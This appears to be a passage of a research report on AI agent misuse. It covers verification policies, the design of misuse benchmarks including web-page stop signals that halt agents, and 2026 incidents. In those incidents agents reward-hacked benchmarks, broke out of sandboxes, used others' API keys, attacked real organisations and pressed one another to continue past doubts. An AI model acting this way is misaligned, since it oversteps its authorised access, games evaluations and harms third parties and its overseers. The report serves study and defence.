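A thief might try to use an approved customer's account instead, and both companies' documents suggest they are concerned about this. Anthropic requires more than a password to log in and will tighten its rules on 15 December 2026. It prohibits some activities in every tier, including extortion and attacks meant to knock a service offline. It also warns that its safeguards may block permitted work.

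Verification also doesn't keep an honest user's agent within scope. OpenAI is trying to train agents to stay within it. Its *GPT‑6 Cyber*, announced in November 2026, describes a model for finding and confirming vulnerabilities while staying within limits that researchers set. Access to the model requires separate approval in addition to Daybreak Red.

These schemes work best for organisations that already have a security team, so Joan fits awkwardly into them. She owns the site and can clearly give permission to test it, but she is not a security professional. Anthropic lets anyone use its ordinary models to review code and repair known problems, which may be all she needs. If she wanted a full penetration test, she would have to hire a firm, and the firm would need both access for its own staff and Anthropic's approval to do security work for customers.

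### Requests about people

The Anthropic policy names verification programmes for cybersecurity and the life sciences, but none for journalists, investigators or others who research people. Approval for security work does not help them, because it adjusts only the cybersecurity safeguards.

The policy's rules about people also depend far more on purpose. It prohibits compiling a dossier on someone, or unmasking an anonymous account, to harass, intimidate, surveil or harm them. It exempts journalism and consensual tracking, provided they do not serve a prohibited purpose. These distinctions are sensible, but they depend on the requester's purpose, which Linder and colleagues consider impossible to infer reliably from a request. If a stalker does not state his reasons, the model has little to apply the rule to, which may partly explain why refusals in the profiling experiments followed no obvious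 principle.

The consent of the person being profiled is the nearest equivalent of a website owner's permission, and some existing systems use it. In the United States, an employer who wants a background report from a reporting agency must first get the applicant's written permission and certify to the agency what the report is for. An AI company could copy this arrangement for recruiters and landlords. It could also let people search for information about themselves after proving their identity with the same documents that Anthropic already accepts from security researchers.

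Requiring the subject's consent would not work in the journalist's case, because the council leader would refuse and asking would reveal the investigation. An AI company could instead verify that the user is a journalist, but neither Britain nor the United States licenses journalists, partly because whoever issued the licences could withhold them from critics. A company that decided who counted as a journalist would gain some of the same power. Freelancers and people investigating their own landlords would probably be the first to lose out, much as small website owners do in the security programmes.

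Verification would also be less reassuring for personal data searches than it is for scans. The sergeant in the *Van Buren* case was a real police officer with lawful access to the database, and he used that access to look up a woman for money. A verified professional who misuses an agent to find a former partner needs only one successful search, and the company may have no reason to notice it among hundreds of legitimate ones.

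Judging the content looks more promising, even though the five dimensions were not designed for it. A provider could estimate how much an answer would help someone harm the person, how bad that harm could be and how often honest users ask for such things, then weigh these estimates against the answer's public value. A request for the council leader's company holdings and planning votes would do well on that test, while a request for the evenings when Joan Pettifer's house is empty would do badly, no matter who made it.

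Requests are hardest to judge when they seek a fact that serves legitimate use and misuse equally well, above all a home address. A journalist may need it to match a politician to a property record, a lawyer to deliver court papers, and an old friend to send a card. It may also be the last fact a stalker needs to find his target. A company could have its agent answer the journalist's underlying question, such as whether a builder ever owned the politician's house, without revealing the address. This would help some honest users and keep the address from the stalker, but the lawyer would still have to find it another way.

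## How test scenarios are built

Testing how an agent responds to misuse requires asking it to do something harmful. Doing this on the open web could expose real people or probe real sites without permission, so researchers usually build a substitute, such as an imitation website with invented people or products, where the agent can safely act on the request. Many of the refusal and success rates in earlier sections come from such tests, and small design choices can change the results a great deal.

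### The parts of a test

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether an agent will gather the phone numbers of a music school's teachers for someone who plans to harass them. She first builds an imitation of a school's website on her own computer, with a home page, a timetable and a staff page, so that anything the agent copies or breaks belongs to her. The imitation also stays the same from run to run, whereas a real school might redesign its site between her tests of two models. She runs everything in a sandbox, a closed environment meant to keep the agent from affecting real systems, although this isolation sometimes fails.

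The researcher fills the staff page with invented records, which protects real teachers and rules out memory as an explanation for success. A real teacher's number may have been in the model's training data, but the model can supply an invented one only by reading the page. Inventing the records also gives the researcher a complete list of right answers, which is why Wen and Li added synthetic interviews to their study of real ones.

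The tester writes the harmful request in advance and gives every model the same words, because improvising might push one model harder than another. If the request sounds openly vicious, every model may refuse, and the results won't show how the models differ. If it sounds too mild, an agent that complies may have done nothing wrong.

For each harmful request, she also writes a matched benign task that needs the same skills, such as finding out from the staff page who teaches the cello. *Harness Matters* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses such pairs because an agent that returns no phone numbers may have refused the request or may have got stuck in a menu. It counts the failure as a defence only if the same agent can complete the benign task. Matched tasks also expose an agent that refuses everything, which would get full marks if it were tested only on harmful requests. *CyberDualEval*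 included safe requests for the same reason.

A record of each step shows which pages the agent opened and what it typed, clicked and sent. The agent's last message is less reliable, because an agent may collect all the requested data and then apologise, or report success after achieving nothing. Wu and colleagues record the steps on the web page instead of relying on the agent's own logs, which differ between products and which commercial agents may not reveal.

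Finally, the researcher needs a scoring rule, fixed before the first run so that she cannot move the line once she has seen the results. Feng, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Testing LLM Agents at Scale*, define a test by the violation to look for, the starting state of the environment and a program that checks whether the violation took place:

*y* = *V*(*τ*, *s*)

Here *τ* is the record of steps, *s* is the final state of the environment, and *V* is the checking program. The result *y* is 1 if the violation happened and 0 otherwise. In the music school example, *V* might check for the invented phone numbers in a message the agent sent. An agent that only announces a plan to collect them scores 0. Feng and colleagues criticise earlier tests for counting a harmful request, an attempt or a statement of intent as a completed violation.

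Refusals are harder to score with a program because agents phrase them in many ways, so researchers often have a language model judge the record, then compare its verdicts with people's. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes agents that decline because a request is harmful from agents that say they lack the means to carry it out. An agent that says "I have no access to that page" might well have complied if it had access. The paper also cautions that an agent may be unwilling to comply even if it never explicitly refuses.

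### Two earlier designs

Andriushchenko and colleagues released AgentHarm, an early test of misuse, in October 2024. *Can We Stop Malicious AI?* (Lee, Kim and Park, 2025) reports that AgentHarm has 440 tasks in 11 categories of harm, and that the model Mistral Large 2 scored 82.2% for harm even though the requests were undisguised.

AgentHarm is entirely text-based and uses synthetic tools. In such a test, an email tool may just return a message that the email was sent. These tools are cheap and safe, and they behave the same way every time. But an agent that uses them never has to find a button, read a cluttered page or recover from a navigation mistake. In *SAFEARENA*, Tur, Meade and colleagues (2025) argue that this limits how much such tests reveal about real use.

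SafeArena uses four working websites: a discussion forum, an online shop, a code-sharing platform and a system for managing a retail business. It has 250 harmful tasks, 50 each on misinformation, illegal activity, harassment, cybercrime and social bias. Each has a benign counterpart that is worded similarly and needs similar skills. For example, both tasks in a pair might involve adding a product to the shop, which is harmful for one product but routine for the other. The researchers wrote 150 of the pairs by hand and had a language model draft the other 100. Three of the researchers then reviewed all 500 tasks.

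SafeArena sorts each attempt at a harmful task into one of four levels: the agent refuses at once, starts and then refuses, tries and fails, or succeeds. Human graders who reviewed Claude 3.5 Sonnet's records on the handwritten tasks found that it refused 18.8% immediately and another 45.1% after starting, so checking only the first reply would have missed most of its refusals. A late refusal doesn't always prevent harm, because an agent collecting personal data may already have displayed some of it.

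Tur and colleagues also calculate a safety score that accounts for an agent's ability. They take the benign tasks the agent completed and find the percentage whose harmful counterparts it did not complete. If an agent completes 100 benign tasks and 45 of their harmful counterparts, it scores 55.

| Model | Harmful tasks refused | Safety score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.0% | 55.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 30.0% | 35.7 |
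| Llama 3.2 90B | 11.4% | 34.0 |
| GPT-4o | 31.4% | 31.7 |
| Qwen2-VL 72B | 0.7% | 21.5 |

The adjustment reduces the effect of ability but does not remove it. Llama scored slightly higher than GPT-4o even though it refused only about a third as often. Llama struggled with both benign and harmful tasks, and an unreliable agent can complete a benign task and then fail at its harmful counterpart without refusing it.

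SafeArena reports that GPT-4o completed 34.7% of harmful requests in its abstract, but 22.8% in its conclusion. The 34.7% cannot be a share of the full set of 250 tasks, because 86 tasks would be 34.4% and 87 would be 34.8%. It matches 52 of the 150 handwritten tasks, so it probably comes from a language model's verdicts on those. The 22.8% is exactly 57 of 250 and probably comes from automatic checks of the websites on the full set. GPT-4o completed 34.4% of the benign tasks, so it was noticeably less successful at harmful tasks than at benign ones if the lower figure is used, but not if the higher one is.

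Tur and colleagues acknowledge that an agent can recognise every harmful task in SafeArena from the request alone. The benchmark therefore does not cover dual-use requests, which cause the most trouble in practice. They also describe their automatic checks as brittle. The checks may classify an agent as harmless if it posts an abusive message on the wrong forum.

### The same model in chat and in a browser

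The models in SafeArena had received safety training, yet four of the five attempted more than two thirds of the harmful tasks. One likely reason is that developers train models to refuse mainly in conversation. Chiang, Lee and colleagues found in *Why Are Web AI Agents More Vulnerable Than Standalone LLMs?* (2025) that a model can refuse a request in a chat window and then carry it out in a browser.

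They gave GPT-4o ten harmful requests, three times each. As a chatbot it refused all 30. As a web agent on imitation sites it refused 16 outright and made no objection to the other 14 (46.7%), and it completed the harmful task in ten cases. To find out why, they added the parts of an agent to the chatbot in stages:

| Set-up | Outright refusals |
|---|---|
| Chatbot | 30 of 30 |
| With the user's goal in the model's standing instructions | 28 of 30 |
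| Also choosing actions one step at a time | 22 of 30 |
| Also seeing web pages and its own past actions | 16 of 30 |

The first drop is too small to mean much. A plausible explanation for the later ones is that an agent deciding only what to click next may not consider where the clicks are leading, and may overlook the original request in a long record of pages. With only ten different requests, the experiment gives at best a rough estimate of each part's effect. The gap of 14 refusals between chatbot and agent is much harder to attribute to chance.

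*Behavior Beyond Text* (October 2026), a larger study, found the same kind of gap in other models. Gupta, Saha and colleagues wrote each request in a chat version and in versions for a model with tools. Their agents were simpler than web agents, and each had five tools for work in finance, healthcare, education or law. The researchers used 20 fixed rules to judge whether the model had used a tool unsafely, for instance by requesting protected data.

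Gupta and colleagues measured how often a model made an unsafe tool call, counting only harmful requests that the same model had refused in chat. This keeps a model's general willingness to refuse from distorting the comparison. The rate ranged from 10% to 52% across five open models. It was highest for Qwen3-14B, which refused about 289 of 384 harmful requests in chat and acted unsafely on about 150 of those 289 when it had tools.

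Command R 7B had the lowest figure, making unsafe calls after only 10% of its chat refusals, but this is another example of how inability can look like safety. The model used a tool on just 11% of harmful requests, and every one of those calls was unsafe. It also tended not to use tools for benign requests.

The versions with tools named the tools to use, so the comparison involves a change in wording as well as in set-up. The fixed rules also flagged between 1.4% and 3.4% of benign runs, but this error is too small to explain most of the gap. Reminding the models about safety reduced the gap in all five, from 25% to 3% for Gemma 3 27B but only from 63% to 39% for Qwen3-14B.

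Gupta and colleagues also found a pattern of internal activity associated with refusal, which weakened in four of the five models when tools were available. Restoring it prevented some unsafe tool calls, mostly because the model then used no tool at all. Refusing a request in chat and refusing to carry it out with tools therefore seem to rely on partly the same internal mechanisms.

Neither study tested a current frontier model, so the size of the gap in today's best agents is uncertain. Still, a developer who wants to know whether an agent will compile a dossier has to give the agent a website and watch what it does.

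### An imitation university and an imitation shop

KILLBENCH is one of the few benchmarks that test both collecting personal data and scanning for vulnerabilities, the tasks that concern a music school like Joan Pettifer's. Lee, Kim and Park, of the South Korean university POSTECH, first posted it in November 2025, and the results below come from a later revision. It tests whether a website's owner can stop a misused agent by placing a signal in the site's pages, so its scenarios need agents that are already doing something harmful.

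Lee and colleagues started from SafeArena and kept its websites and five categories of harm. But its requests were so blatantly harmful that newer models often refused them while planning, before opening the page with the signal, which left nothing to measure. The researchers therefore added three scenarios in which the harm is less obvious, each on a new website.

The test scenarios use purpose-built websites. The one for collecting personal data is a university site with a home page, programme information, a contact page and a public staff directory. The directory lists synthetic names, email addresses, phone numbers and departments. To carry out the request, an agent has to find the directory and copy the details into a list, much as the agents in the KAIST experiment did with real professors. The site for vulnerability scanning is an electronics shop with searchable products and a contact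 form, and the form's page contains the sort of clues an intruder might look for. The third site is a news portal, used for requests to write divisive content.

GPT-5.2's behaviour supports the decision to add milder requests. In one set of trials, it refused 62% of the cybercrime requests inherited from SafeArena before it had seen any signal. It refused only 5% of the requests to collect personal data and 2% of the requests to scan the shop. Those low rates are informative because the milder requests look more like the ones a real stalker or intruder would send.

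The three new scenarios have 100 requests each, made by wording ten basic requests in ten ways. Another 250 requests are based on SafeArena's harmful tasks, for a total of 550 harmful requests. Lee and colleagues also kept SafeArena's 250 benign tasks as a control.

The researchers first ran the harmful requests without any signal, so that only the model's own refusal could stop them. Gemma4 completed 99.5% of them, Grok-4.3 92.7%, Qwen3.6 60.5% and GPT-5.2 37.8%. These figures don't show how often the models comply with harmful requests in general, because the researchers had kept only requests that succeeded with at least one of two models, GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet. This had already removed many requests that a cautious model would refuse. It probably raised GPT-5.2's figure in particular, because that model's own results helped determine which requests were kept.

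The 37.8% baseline also averages over very different kinds of request. Lee and colleagues do not break it down by scenario, but one of their signals was so weak that the trials with it are close to trials with no signal. In those trials, GPT-5.2 completed only 20% of the cybercrime requests, compared with 82% of the requests for personal data and 97% of the scans. GPT-5.2 was therefore much more compliant on the two tasks this report covers than its overall figure suggests.

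The researchers may have run or counted the baseline trials, which had no signal, differently from the others. Over all scenarios, GPT-5.2 completed 57.6% of requests with the weak signal but only 37.8% with none, and Qwen3.6 completed 90.9% with the weak signal and 60.5% with none. A signal meant to stop agents is unlikely to have made them complete so many more requests. The figures for Gemma4 and Grok-4.3 don't show this pattern.

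### Stop signals in web pages

A company that runs a model can stop an agent directly, but a website owner can change only the site. Any signal meant to stop the agent must therefore be something the agent reads. Liu, Zha and Chen used hidden text in this way to protect reporters' contact details. Lee and colleagues tested four signals and placed each one in the second page the agent visited.

They then used the record of steps to sort every trial into one of four outcomes. A language model judged, step by step, whether the agent had refused, and a refusal counted only if the agent did not later resume the task. One person checked 100 of these judgements and largely agreed with them (Cohen's kappa, which runs on the same scale as Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.88). The outcomes for GPT-5.2 with a signal called AutoGuard were:

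| Outcome | Share of harmful requests |
|---|---|
| Refused before seeing the signal | 24.18% |
| Stopped on first seeing the signal | 62.75% |
| Stopped later, after doing part of the task | 0.91% |
| Ran to the end | 12.16% |

The signal had no chance to affect the first group, so Lee and colleagues leave that group out when they calculate the halt rate:

62.75 / (100 − 24.18) = 62.75 / 75.82 = 82.76%

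Without this correction, a signal would seem weaker the more often a model refused on its own. The corrected rate can overstate the signal's effect, because it counts every refusal at that point as caused by the signal, including any that the model would have made anyway. Comparing the share of trials that ran to the end avoids this problem. That share fell from 37.8% without a signal to 12.16% with it, a drop of about 68%, though the comparison depends on the doubtful baseline. In about 90% of the halts, the model's reasoning cited the signal as a reason for stopping, so the signal probably caused most of them.

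AutoGuard's halt rate varied considerably between the two tasks and, for scanning, between models:

| Model | PII collection | Vulnerability scanning |
|---|---|---|
| Grok-4.3 | 99.0% | 76.8% |
| Qwen3.6 | 93.9% | 71.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 92.6% | 76.5% |
| Gemma4 | 83.0% | 9.0% |

These rates somewhat overstate how well the signal works, because Lee and colleagues had developed AutoGuard on the same three new scenarios, though with different models and reworded requests. It often did worse on the SafeArena scenarios, which were not used to develop it. Qwen3.6 stopped in only 14% of the cybercrime trials it had not already refused, while GPT-5.2 stopped in 89%.

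Operators can also prepare an agent to resist such signals. Setting up GPT-5.2 to do so cut the halt rate across all scenarios from 82.76% to 18.52%. The signals might therefore stop a casual snooper but do little against an experienced intruder.

The biggest drawback is that the signals also disrupt honest users' tasks. GPT-5.2 completed 78.66% of the 250 benign tasks without a signal, but only 22.00% with AutoGuard in the pages. AutoGuard was still the least disruptive of the signals that worked. Two others reduced benign success to 0.80% and 1.60%, effectively shutting agents out. The fourth left it at 48.39%, but stopped GPT-5.2 in only about 6% of harmful trials.

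Because most visitors are honest, the harm is even greater than it appears from these percentages. If agents made 10,000 visits to a site, 100 of them for harmful purposes, and AutoGuard worked as it did for GPT-5.2, it would immediately stop about 63 of the harmful visits. It would also cause about 5,600 harmless visits to fail that would otherwise have succeeded. Lee and colleagues suggest placing signals only where misuse does the most damage, such as pages for payments or bulk downloads. Fewer honest agents would then encounter a signal, but they did not test this approach.

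KILLBENCH takes its benign tasks from SafeArena, so they match SafeArena's harmful tasks but not the new privacy and security ones. No benign task has an agent look up one professor's email address for a prospective student, or check the electronics shop for vulnerabilities on its owner's behalf. The benchmark can be used to test whether AutoGuard disrupts ordinary work on a forum or a shop, but not whether it can distinguish a student's request from a harasser's on the university site.

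### Limits of imitation

Lee and colleagues recorded whether an agent ran a KILLBENCH request to the end, but did not score whether it did any harm. An agent that finished might have copied the whole staff directory, missed half of it or reported a flaw that did not exist. They left harm out because a signal adds confusing text to the page, and they could not have told whether an agent that failed afterwards had been confused or had stopped deliberately. The fact that 97% of scans ran to the end therefore does not mean that 97% would have helped an intruder. Benchmarks such as CVE-Bench, which require a working exploit, give better evidence about that.

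Each combination of model, signal and type of agent also had only one run. GPT-5.2's halt rate of 76.5% for scanning with AutoGuard is based on the 98 requests that the model did not refuse at the start, so chance alone could move it by about eight percentage points in either direction. The true uncertainty is probably larger, because the requests are variations on only ten basic ones and a model may treat all versions of one request alike. Gemma4's rate of 9% is clearly different from GPT-5.2's, but the small difference between GPT-5.2 and Grok-4.3 could be due to chance.

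The test also guarantees that the agent sees the signal, unless it refuses first. On a real site, an agent might never open the page containing the signal, or its software might cut the text off. If only half of the agents received the signal and 82.76% of those stopped, about 41% of all agents would stop. Lee and colleagues therefore describe their rates as an upper bound on how well a signal would work in practice.

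The software around a model also affects security. Wu and colleagues ran several agent programs with several models and found that the program, the model and the combination of the two all had significant effects. GPT-5.2's results in KILLBENCH may therefore not carry over to commercial products. Refusal rates also differed between products in the profiling experiments.

Imitation sites are also simpler than real ones, which can make an agent look both more cautious and more capable than it is. When Chiang and colleagues repeated their experiment on real websites, outright refusals fell from 16 of 30 to 3. Completed harmful tasks also fell, from 10 to 1, because the agent struggled with the more complicated pages. Agents have improved a great deal since then, so complicated pages probably protect people less than they did in 2025.

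One alternative is to use real services and block only the last step. *It Lied to a Doctor to Buy Poison Ingredients* (2026) describes tests in which researchers gave phone-operating agents harmful tasks in live apps and intercepted the final action. Four of the five agents completed at least 78% of the tasks and almost never refused. This design avoids relying on a simplified imitation, but every action before the last one reaches a real service. It would suit tests of purchases or messages, where the harm comes at the end, but would be a poor fit for vulnerability scans, because every probe touches somebody's system.

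A model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave differently. For example, a directory of professors who appear nowhere else on the web is a fairly strong sign of a test. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 open models, warns that safety claims based on benchmarks can mislead unless researchers specify which kind of evaluation awareness they measured.

The evidence on how recognising a test changes a model's behaviour comes mostly from other settings. *SayDo* (2026) tested models that control robots. Their visible reasoning suggested that they suspected a test in 19% of hazardous tasks with a single reply and 6% of those where they acted over many steps. Most of these cases came from DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which behaved unsafely in 24% of the episodes where it seemed suspicious and 39% of the others. Suspicion may not have caused this difference,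 because the most obviously dangerous tasks could have prompted both the suspicion and the caution.

Chiang and colleagues found that their web agent refused more often on imitation sites, although they had expected a model that recognised an imitation to take the harm less seriously. If recognition does make models more careful, a low compliance rate in a test is weaker evidence of how a model would behave in real use than a high one. GPT-5.2 might have refused partly because it suspected that the people on the university site weren't real, but extra caution during a test cannot explain why Gemma4 completed 99.5% of the requests.

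## Agents that probe real systems without being told to

AI companies use refusals, identity checks and usage policies mainly to stop people who intend harm. These measures are little help if an agent starts probing websites while it works for someone who only wants a statistic.

In 2026, AI agents repeatedly probed real systems without being told to. Some were looking up public data at the time. Others were instructed to attack an invented target in security tests but went on to attack real organisations. No one has shown that anyone wanted the agents to probe or attack these real systems.

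### Looking up statistics

One question in DeepSearchQA, a Google benchmark for web research, is which of four US states had the most school counsellors per student reported as a victim of race-related harassment. Agents have to answer it using figures that the Department of Education publishes online. On 17 June 2026, agents apparently working on this question made more than 200,000 requests to the department's site. At one point they made a crude, unsuccessful attempt to get past the site's normal filters.

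In *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites*, Cable, Chiu and colleagues (2026) reconstructed this from the records of a Portuguese web archive. Several of them work at Transluce, a nonprofit AI research laboratory. More than 10,000 of the requests carried a tag beginning with "oai", which suggests a link to OpenAI, and nearly all of those matched the question about counsellors. The department said it had seen no effect on its services. A federal website can handle two or three requests a second for a day, but the same traffic might have overwhelmed the site of Joan Pettifer's music school.

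Outsiders uncovered most of this activity within about a month. In early September, the Nightingale collective, a group of independent researchers, reported that AI agents had been leaving each other messages on an obscure German wiki. OpenAI later confirmed that the agents were its own. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say*, reports that the researcher Kenneth DeGraff also found that agents had searched the web for exposed API keys (passcodes that let software use an online service) and had used other people's keys to get figures from the FBI's crime statistics site.

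Transluce then looked through the public records of a web security service. In Cable, Chiu and colleagues (2026), in *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net*, the researchers report attempts to exploit flaws at three data providers. A week later they added the Department of Education and a Canadian archive. The table lists these five cases and one that OpenAI reported to the Australian government:

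| Target | Date in 2026 | Result | Link to OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of New Mexico digital library | 25–26 May | Apparently failed | Not established |
| Data USA, a public statistics site | 28 May | Apparently failed | Linked to the wiki agents |
| Library and Archives Canada | 28 May and 9 June | Apparently failed | Not established |
| US Department of Education | 17 June | Failed | Tag in the requests |
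| Australian Institute of Health and Welfare | 20–21 June | Apparently failed | Linked to the wiki agents |
| Australia's Medicare statistics portal | 18 July | Succeeded | OpenAI acknowledged it |

The failed attempts were small in scale. Only 13 of 899 requests to the Canadian archive carried an attack, and overall the agents seemed to be searching for divorce records from 1905 to 1911. But Transluce had only public records, so it could not rule out that the agents had succeeded by other means.

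At the first three data providers, the agents tried attacks only after ordinary ways of getting the data had failed. Transluce found a milder form of the same behaviour as early as 6 March, when an agent looking for Thai drug-enforcement statistics tried increasingly indirect methods as each one failed. Cable and colleagues say the evidence is consistent with the agents having learned this over several training runs, but does not prove it.

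### The Australian portal

The Medicare portal gives researchers aggregate figures on health spending and drug subsidies. According to ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026), an OpenAI agent got into the infrastructure behind it on 18 July. The government said the agent had accessed no personal information. Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, called the information it did access "not particularly sensitive" and said it had since become public. iTnews' *Australian Medicare data portal "infiltrated" by OpenAI agent* reports that the agent accessed both public files and files that were not public at the time.

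OpenAI told the government about the intrusion on 10 September, 54 days after it happened, in an email to a department's generic address. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said this had taken "way too long". Officials were not confident they knew what the agent had done until OpenAI gave them a technical briefing almost two weeks after the email. Australia's security agencies had not detected the breach.

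Albanese announced an inquiry that would consider whether OpenAI could face criminal charges. Computer misuse laws are hard to apply to such a case. The British offence, for example, applies only to a person who knows the access is unauthorised, and there is no public evidence that anyone at OpenAI knew about this access while it was happening. Australian law may differ on this point.

The agent's purpose is also unclear. Albanese assumed its interest in medicine spending was commercial. However, Сизов (2026), in *Протягом місяців агенти OpenAI атакували онлайн-бази даних, щоб знайти маловідомі факти*, reports that Albanese also said the activity was apparently part of an evaluation of information search. The second explanation fits the other cases better, since the question about school counsellors came from a published benchmark and a company would have little commercial use for divorce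 records from 1905.

### What counts as hacking

The Express Tribune (2026) reported on 10 September that the agents' behaviour on third-party websites did not amount to hacking and was in some respects closer to spam. That is a reasonable description of the messages on wikis. It was also a reasonable summary of what was public at the time, two weeks before the reports from Transluce and Australia.

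The FBI case is less clear. The researchers who publicised it stressed that the agents had only got round restrictions on automated visitors, not broken into a private database. The data is meant for the public, and almost anyone can obtain a key to the site. But the agents used other people's keys without permission. One user's key then ended up in a public Vanderbilt University log, because the agents had sent their queries there.

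The total number of affected sites is still uncertain. *OpenAI software attempted to secretly scrape data from dozens of prominent websites* (Smalley, 2026) reports that Asymmetric Security, a digital forensics company, counted 55 from March to 20 September. Most of the data the agents took was public. The company also found that the agents had tried to create accounts and locate exposed configuration files, and it found evidence that they had tried to erase records. OpenAI told ITPro that its review was still under way and that its agents' break-in at Hugging Face remained the most serious incident (*OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought*).

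These counts come largely from traces the agents happened to leave where outsiders could read them, so the counts probably miss some cases. Fortune (2026) quotes Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, as saying the transparency laws passed so far in the United States would not cover these events. The EU's AI Act may require a company to report such events.

An agent can also start collecting personal data without being asked. *Agent Meltdowns*, a study from May 2026, describes an agent that began compiling a dossier on a person after it ran into an ordinary error. A safeguard that checks only for a stalker's request would miss both this case and the unrequested identifications that Ko and colleagues saw.

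### Hugging Face

The most serious incident began while OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a benchmark that tests whether models can find and exploit vulnerabilities. The agents had fewer safeguards than OpenAI's public products and were supposed to work separately, without internet access. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), they found ways to work together and access the internet. In July 2026 they broke into parts of OpenAI's own research systems and into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. They obtained some private data and copied private evaluation data into a public dataset.

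The agents were looking for answers to the test. OpenAI calls this reward hacking, which means completing a task in an unintended way to get a higher score. The benchmark had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever answered correctly. Those 198 made up 22% of the benchmark but 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on a message board they had improvised. The agents rarely gave up, and some took greater risks the longer they worked.

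Much of the intrusion could not have raised the agents' scores. Most of the agents had already obtained the expected answer by cheating, but after reading about the benchmark online, they concluded that they also had to show they had found it in the intended way. They kept attacking Hugging Face for that purpose, although OpenAI's version of the test did not check how they had found the answer.

One agent noted in its reasoning that attacking Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized", and then mentioned the goal. Another hesitated to run unauthorised code, but a third agent told it to go ahead and set a six-minute deadline. A group of agents can therefore behave worse than a test of one agent would predict, because other agents can press an agent to continue when its doubts might otherwise have stopped it.

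OpenAI missed several chances to intervene. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a team saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet in late May. The people who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not know how significant this was. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, three days before an alert led OpenAI to investigate. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* says the company concluded that its models' alignment had failed as much as its security.

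The UK AI Security Institute had a similar problem later that month. Willison (2026) quotes its report on tests from 25 to 28 July, in which agents took unsanctioned action on the live internet in 19 instances across 122 attempts at two challenges. If each instance came from a separate attempt, that is about one attempt in six. The agents targeted real people and organisations but did not succeed, and the institute knew of no resulting harm. The instances involved models from both OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI notes that its models ran with reduced safeguards, under conditions unlike ordinary use.

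### Anthropic's four incidents

OpenAI's disclosure in July prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs, which found three incidents. The review had missed some records, and a fourth incident turned up in August. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

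| Model | What it did | Why it stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into an outside machine and read one person's information | Used up its token budget |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company with nearly the same name as its fictional target, downloaded user data and deleted a user's account | Lost access |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published malicious software that 15 outside systems installed, then entered a security company's database | Session timed out |
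| Internal research model | Lost contact with its target, looked for others and broke into a real company's system | Recognised the company as real |

Each test was a capture-the-flag challenge against a fictional organisation. According to the instructions, there was no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left a connection open. Neither Irregular, which had built the tests, nor Anthropic had noticed it. The instructions also did not specify which systems were in scope.

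On 30 July, Anthropic argued that these incidents were closer to operational failures than to alignment failures. Its models had been told they were in a simulation, so they treated the real systems they encountered as part of the exercise. A human tester with the same instructions might have made the same mistake, at least at first.

In September, Anthropic withdrew this explanation. It said it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on Claude's own statements about them. In its new analysis, Anthropic still attributes the exposure of real systems to the misconfiguration, but it also finds two faults in the models. One is biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence selectively to justify what it is doing. The other is recklessness, a willingness to take harmful actions in the narrow pursuit of a task.

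### What the models did with the evidence

The strongest evidence of biased reasoning comes from Mythos 5. Anthropic took the results the model had received during the incident and showed them one at a time to fresh copies. The copies judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system, but during the incident the model had clearly identified only 1% that way in its reasoning.

This comparison alone does not prove bias. The model in the incident had read that it was in a simulation, and it would have been odd to ignore that. The copies were also answering a direct question, whereas the model in the incident often did not discuss whether a result was real. Anthropic therefore replayed parts of the incident with edited evidence. At the point just before the model committed to publishing the malicious software, clearer signs of a real system made it say the target might be real in about 88%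 of replays, up from 11%, but it carried on at about the same rate, roughly 45%.

If a belief that it was in a simulation had caused the model's actions, that change in its output should have come with a large change in what it did. Only telling it bluntly that it was dealing with a live host on the public internet stopped it from publishing the software by its original route. Even then, it looked for a simulated way to publish it in 22% of replays.

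Opus 4.7 made a different mistake. It correctly identified the company as real, but treated the matching name and reachable site as evidence that the company had agreed to take part. It almost never checked who had given permission. When Anthropic replayed the incident, the model kept engaging with the company's site about 69% of the time. Evidence that the company had existed for years made no difference, but a notice on the site forbidding access cut the figure to 23%, mostly for actions that only read data. A forceful instruction from the operator cut it to zero.

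The internal research model had looked like the encouraging case in July because it stopped by itself. But in replays from the point where it had stopped, it did so within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. If each further ten actions carried an independent 5.5% chance of stopping, the model would have stopped within a hundred actions about 43% of the time. If its decisions were strongly correlated, it might have continued indefinitely. Anthropic does not know which is closer to the truth.

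Anthropic also examined the models' internal activity and found weak signs that some of their statements did not reflect their internal state, but it considers those results inconclusive. The replays are better evidence because they compare the same model under different conditions, although other language models did most of the grading. METR, an independent evaluator, agreed to investigate the incidents separately, which matters because Anthropic was judging its own product and had already changed its mind once.

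### Newer models in a simulated repeat

Anthropic then built simulated tests that recreated parts of the incidents. In one test, the only solution to a security challenge was outside the stated scope. Anthropic counted the runs in which a model did something severely harmful, such as planting malicious software or breaking into another party's system. A second set of tests used ordinary coding tasks that a model could finish only by probing or breaking the limits of its sandbox.

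| Model | Severely harmful action in the security challenge | Tried to cross the sandbox's limits |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

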